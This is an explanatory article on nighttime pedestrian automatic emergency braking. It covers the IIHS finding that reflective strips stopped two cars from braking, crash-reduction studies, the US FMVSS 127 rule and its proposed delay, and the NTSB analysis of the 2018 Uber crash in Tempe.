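The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, tested whether clothes that make people more visible to drivers also help automatic braking. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) reports results for three small SUVs from 2023. All three use cameras, and two also have radar.

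Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h while an adult dummy crossed from the near or the far side. Street lighting averaged 0, 10 or 20 lux, and 20 lux is the level US federal guidance recommends for crosswalks. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

- black clothing
- black clothing with a reflective running jacket
- black clothing with reflective strips, 3 cm wide, at the main joints and on the limbs
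- white clothing

The team tested all 24 combinations of direction, lighting and outfit with low beams. It also tested two conditions with high beams, no street lighting and a dummy in black. Each condition had up to three runs, and the team stopped early if a car clearly failed or succeeded twice in a row.

Of the 167 runs, 99 ended in a collision. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 46 of 55 runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 52 of 59, and the Subaru Forester in 1 of 53. For individual conditions, Kidd and Spivey report the percentage of its speed the car lost before impact rather than the number of collisions. A figure below 100% means the car hit the dummy in at least one run.

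| Clothing | Headlights | Honda | Mazda | Subaru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | high, 0 lux | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Black | low | 0% at 0 lux, some braking at 10 and 20 lux | 30%, 31% and 84% at 0, 10 and 20 lux | 100% |
| White | low | over 40% at 10 and 20 lux | about 34% at all levels | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | low | 0% at all levels | 53%, 58% and 62% at 0, 10 and 20 lux | 100% |
| Reflective strips | low | 0% at all levels | 0% at all levels | 100% except in one run |

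An 84% reduction in speed leaves an impact speed of about 6 km/h, while a 31% reduction leaves about 28 km/h. Some of the Mazda's many collisions were therefore at very low speed.

The reflective strips had the clearest effect. At 20 lux, the Mazda lost 84% of its speed before reaching a dummy in black, but it didn't brake at all when strips were added to the same clothes. The Honda also braked for black clothing under street lights but never for the dummy with strips. Only the strips changed in this comparison, which used the same dummy in the same place. Kidd and Spivey ran no significance tests, but each car made about a dozen runs with the strips and never braked, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

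The Subaru's only collision also involved the strips, at 10 lux. The car reduced its speed by an average of 98% over 53 runs, so it lost at most a fifth of its speed in that run. The total is consistent with two successes in each of the 26 conditions plus this failure, so the car probably avoided the dummy in both other runs under the same conditions.

White clothing wasn't consistently safer than black. At 20 lux, the Mazda braked much harder for black. This could be because a white figure may stand out less than a black one against a brightly lit background, but the study measured only the light falling on the crosswalk. Smajić also found that very bright pedestrians were harder to detect in rendered images, though not in photographs.

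Three car models can't represent all cars on the road, and every test used an adult dummy crossing in front of a car moving at the same speed. Still, the results show that clothing can determine whether a production car brakes.

### Why reflective clothing might hinder a detector

Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, so it looks very bright to a driver sitting just behind the headlights. When strips mark the wrists, ankles and other joints, people also recognise the characteristic movement of walking. Earlier experiments with human drivers support both effects.

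It is unknown why the strips stopped two cars from braking. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have treated the bright strips on black clothes as separate segments instead of one human form. They also suspect that testing with standard dummies leads manufacturers to design for a narrow range of appearances. Other possible causes are a lack of reflective clothing in the training images, or strips so bright that the camera loses detail around them. These explanations are all conjecture because the manufacturers' software is not open to inspection.

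The jacket results count somewhat against glare as the main cause in the Mazda. The jacket has a much larger reflective area than the strips, yet the car braked more for it than for plain black at 0 and 10 lux. The Honda didn't brake for the jacket or the strips, so its results don't favour either explanation. A further test could use white strips that don't reflect light back to the car. If the cars still failed to brake, the pattern would be the more likely cause; otherwise, the brightness would be.

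Most work clothing has reflective strips on fluorescent material rather than on black, and Kidd and Spivey leave open whether the same problem occurs with such clothing. The American Automobile Association (AAA) has since tested high-visibility clothing worn by roadside assistance workers. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, the clothing's effect at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. The problem can therefore occur with high-visibility clothing too, though not in every car.

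AAA also found that cars avoided the dummy at night in 60% of tests in 2025, up from none in 2019. The AASHTO Journal concludes that the technology is significantly reducing night-time crashes, but a track test can't show that crashes have fallen.

### Crashes with and without automatic braking

Crash researchers compare cars that have automatic braking with similar cars that don't. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, Cicchino (2022) used models on which the system was optional, so both groups included the same kinds of car. She compared the groups' pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year (one car insured for one year). She also used quasi-induced exposure, which measures driving by the number of crashes that the system shouldn't affect, in this case those in which the car was hit from behind, instead of by insured vehicle years.

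If $P$ is the number of pedestrian crashes and $R$ the number of times a car was hit from behind, with 1 for equipped cars and 0 for unequipped ones, the comparison is

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{P_1/R_1}{P_0/R_0}$$

Suppose the equipped cars have 73 pedestrian crashes and 1,000 rear impacts, and the unequipped cars have 150 pedestrian crashes and 1,500 rear impacts. The odds ratio is 0.073/0.1, or 0.73, which suggests the system prevents 27% of pedestrian crashes. Regression then adjusts for other recorded differences between the groups.

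Cicchino's two methods gave similar overall reductions of 25 to 27%. The next table shows the effect by condition. The lighting figures also appear in Streetsblog USA (2022), and the speed-limit figures come from *Automatic Emergency Braking With Pedestrian Detection Tested*, a news report on the study.

| Condition | Reduction in pedestrian crashes |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% |
| Dawn, dusk or night with artificial lighting | 33% |
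| Dark without street lighting | none found |
| Speed limit of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less | 32% |
| Speed limit of 30 to 35 mph (48 to 56 km/h) | 34% |
| Speed limit of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more | none found |
| Car turning | none found |

IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports no difference in crash risk on unlit roads. That is a stronger claim than finding no evidence of a difference, because a moderate benefit could go undetected in a subgroup with few crashes.

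Darkness and speed may also be confounded, since unlit roads are often fast rural ones. If so, some of the same crashes could explain the missing benefit both in the dark and at 50 mph. The track tests avoid this problem by keeping the speed at 40 km/h. With no street lighting and a dummy in black, both the Honda and the Mazda braked more with high beams than with low beams, so lighting affected braking even at a constant speed.

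The two groups of drivers may still differ in ways the records don't show. People who pay for a safety option may drive more carefully or in different neighbourhoods. Insurance and police records also don't show whether the driver had switched the system off, or whether the car braked by itself.

The comparison with rear impacts would overstate the system's benefit if automatic braking caused other drivers to hit the car from behind more often, because $R_1$ would increase. With 5% more rear impacts, a true reduction of 23% would appear as 27%. A large error of this kind is less likely because the result per insured vehicle year, which doesn't use rear impacts, is similar.

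More recently, *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems to reduce risk of crash* (Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2025) also found that the effect of automatic emergency braking on crash risk varied with lighting. They conclude that current systems have significant potential but are not effective enough to protect pedestrians and cyclists at today's speed limits. Among people who were hit, injuries were no less severe when the car had automatic braking.

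The system may still have made some injuries less severe, despite that last result. Suppose 100 collisions without the system cause 50 minor and 50 serious injuries. If the system prevents 20 of the minor ones and turns 10 of the serious ones into minor ones, 40 of each remain. The share of serious injuries is still 50%, although their number has fallen by a fifth.

These comparisons can test the effect of clothing only if someone records what the pedestrian was wearing. Cicchino's categories describe the road, the light and what the car was doing, but not clothing.

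### The US rule on braking for pedestrians

In May 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued FMVSS 127, a rule that requires automatic braking on new cars and light trucks. Vehicles must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at speeds of up to 45 mph (72 km/h), according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The agency estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year, including those saved in collisions between vehicles.

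The rule's test dummies represent an adult and a child. The tests cover people who stand, walk or run, including a pedestrian who comes out from behind an obstruction. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2024) corrected an error in that last scenario. The tests vary size, movement, occlusion and light to some extent, but not clothing, so a car that fails to respond to people wearing reflective strips could pass. Kidd and Spivey recommend that testing organisations add outfits that change both the dummy's visibility and its apparent shape.

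The deadline for large manufacturers is 1 September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying it to September 2031, with small manufacturers following a year later. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents this as an extension, although it is still a proposal open to public comment. NHTSA's reason is that, in preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

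In January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The case has been on hold since that February. The group considers the requirements practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. NHTSA is more cautious. In its notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency cites "uncertainty in whether the fleet can comply" by 2029 and warns that manufacturers might be unable to sell some vehicles. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

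### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, at 9:58 p.m., an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a Volvo XC90, had Uber's experimental driving system, which used cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The woman was wearing a dark coat at night and was side-on to the car, so the crash looks like an example of several weaknesses that attribute tests are designed to find.

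The investigators' report tells a different story. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs what the system recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | not moving |
| 4.2 | vehicle | not moving |
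| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown | switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | not moving |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. She became visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before impact. Darkness and clothing therefore didn't stop the system from detecting an object, though they might have delayed detection by a car that relied on a camera alone.

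The system never classified her as a pedestrian, so a benchmark that scores only that category would count her as missed in every frame. The NTSB attributes this to where she crossed, because the system's design didn't allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It doesn't attribute the failure to her clothes or the bicycle.

The wrong labels mattered because, whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. It then treated the pedestrian as stationary or, if it had labelled her a vehicle or bicycle for long enough, as travelling along the lane. A tracker that kept her earlier positions could have detected that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane, whatever her label.

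The braking rules added a further failure. To avoid unnecessary emergency stops, Uber limited deceleration to $a = 7$ m/s² and the rate at which it could build up to $j = 5$ m/s³. At a speed $v$, stopping within both limits takes

$$d = v\,t_b - \frac{j\,t_b^3}{6} + \frac{(v-a\,t_b/2)^2}{2a}, \qquad t_b = \frac{a}{j}$$

The build-up time $t_b$ is 1.4 seconds. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 44.6 mph (19.9 m/s), which gives a stopping distance of about 42 m. Based on the recorded speeds, it was then about 50 m from the point of impact, so it could still have stopped within Uber's limits if the system had predicted the pedestrian's path correctly.

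The car was about 22 m from her 1.2 seconds before impact. The system detected the danger, but it was designed to wait one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. After that second it still couldn't avoid the collision within its limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. It did not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

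The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking while its system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement with that braking switched on, and the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it can't show whether the system would have recognised someone in a dark coat with a bicycle. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a crash is unavoidable.

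### From a missed detection to a collision

A miss in one image usually leads to later braking rather than to a collision. Suppose a car brakes only after detecting someone in three consecutive frames, to avoid false alarms. If $p$ is the chance of detection in each frame and the frames are independent, the average number of frames it needs is

$$\frac{1-p^3}{(1-p)\,p^3}$$

With a miss rate of 10%, this takes 3.7 frames on average, and with 50% it takes 14. At 20 frames per second and 40 km/h, the car travels about 2 m in the first case and 8 m in the second before it starts to brake. Braking on dry asphalt takes another 8 m. If the pedestrian comes into view 30 m ahead, the car stops in time on average at either miss rate, but at 12 m it does so only at the 10% rate. Misses that recur from frame to frame can delay braking much longer, which may be why the Honda and Mazda never braked for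 the strips.

This makes it hard to check a benchmark against a track result. When the Honda failed to brake for the jacket, the camera software might have missed the dummy, classified it as something else, or detected it with too little confidence to justify braking. The manufacturer could use the car's internal data to find out which happened, but Kidd and Spivey could only measure how the car moved. A benchmark result for Faster R-CNN can't settle the question either, because nobody outside the company knows how similar the Honda's software is to it.

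Additional sensors can hide a weakness in the camera, as radar and lidar did in Tempe until classification failed, but they don't always help. Two of the three cars in the clothing study had radar, so at least one of the two that didn't respond to the strips had it. Streetsblog USA reports that in earlier IIHS tests of eight cars, radar-equipped models were also no better at identifying pedestrians than those with cameras alone. This may be because the software needs the camera to confirm that a radar signal is a person, but these tests don't show how each car combines its sensors.

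The mix of pedestrians also differs. Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in darkness, according to Kidd and Spivey, whereas CityPersons consists of daytime images. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night. If 5% of the pedestrians in a test set appear at night, its overall miss rate is 5.75%. If 75% do, which is roughly the share in fatal crashes, the rate is 16.25%. Neither figure predicts the number of crashes, because many of the people a detector misses are not in the car's path, and an attentive driver brakes for most of those who are.

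The lack of benefit on unlit roads could therefore have causes other than detectors missing people in the dark, and detectors could still be weak on children or people in unusual poses despite the 32% reduction by day. A more direct test would record the camera images during track runs with the same dummy in each outfit, then run open detectors on those images. If an open detector missed the dummy with reflective strips in the same runs where the car failed to brake, the detector and the car would share a weakness, though possibly for different reasons.
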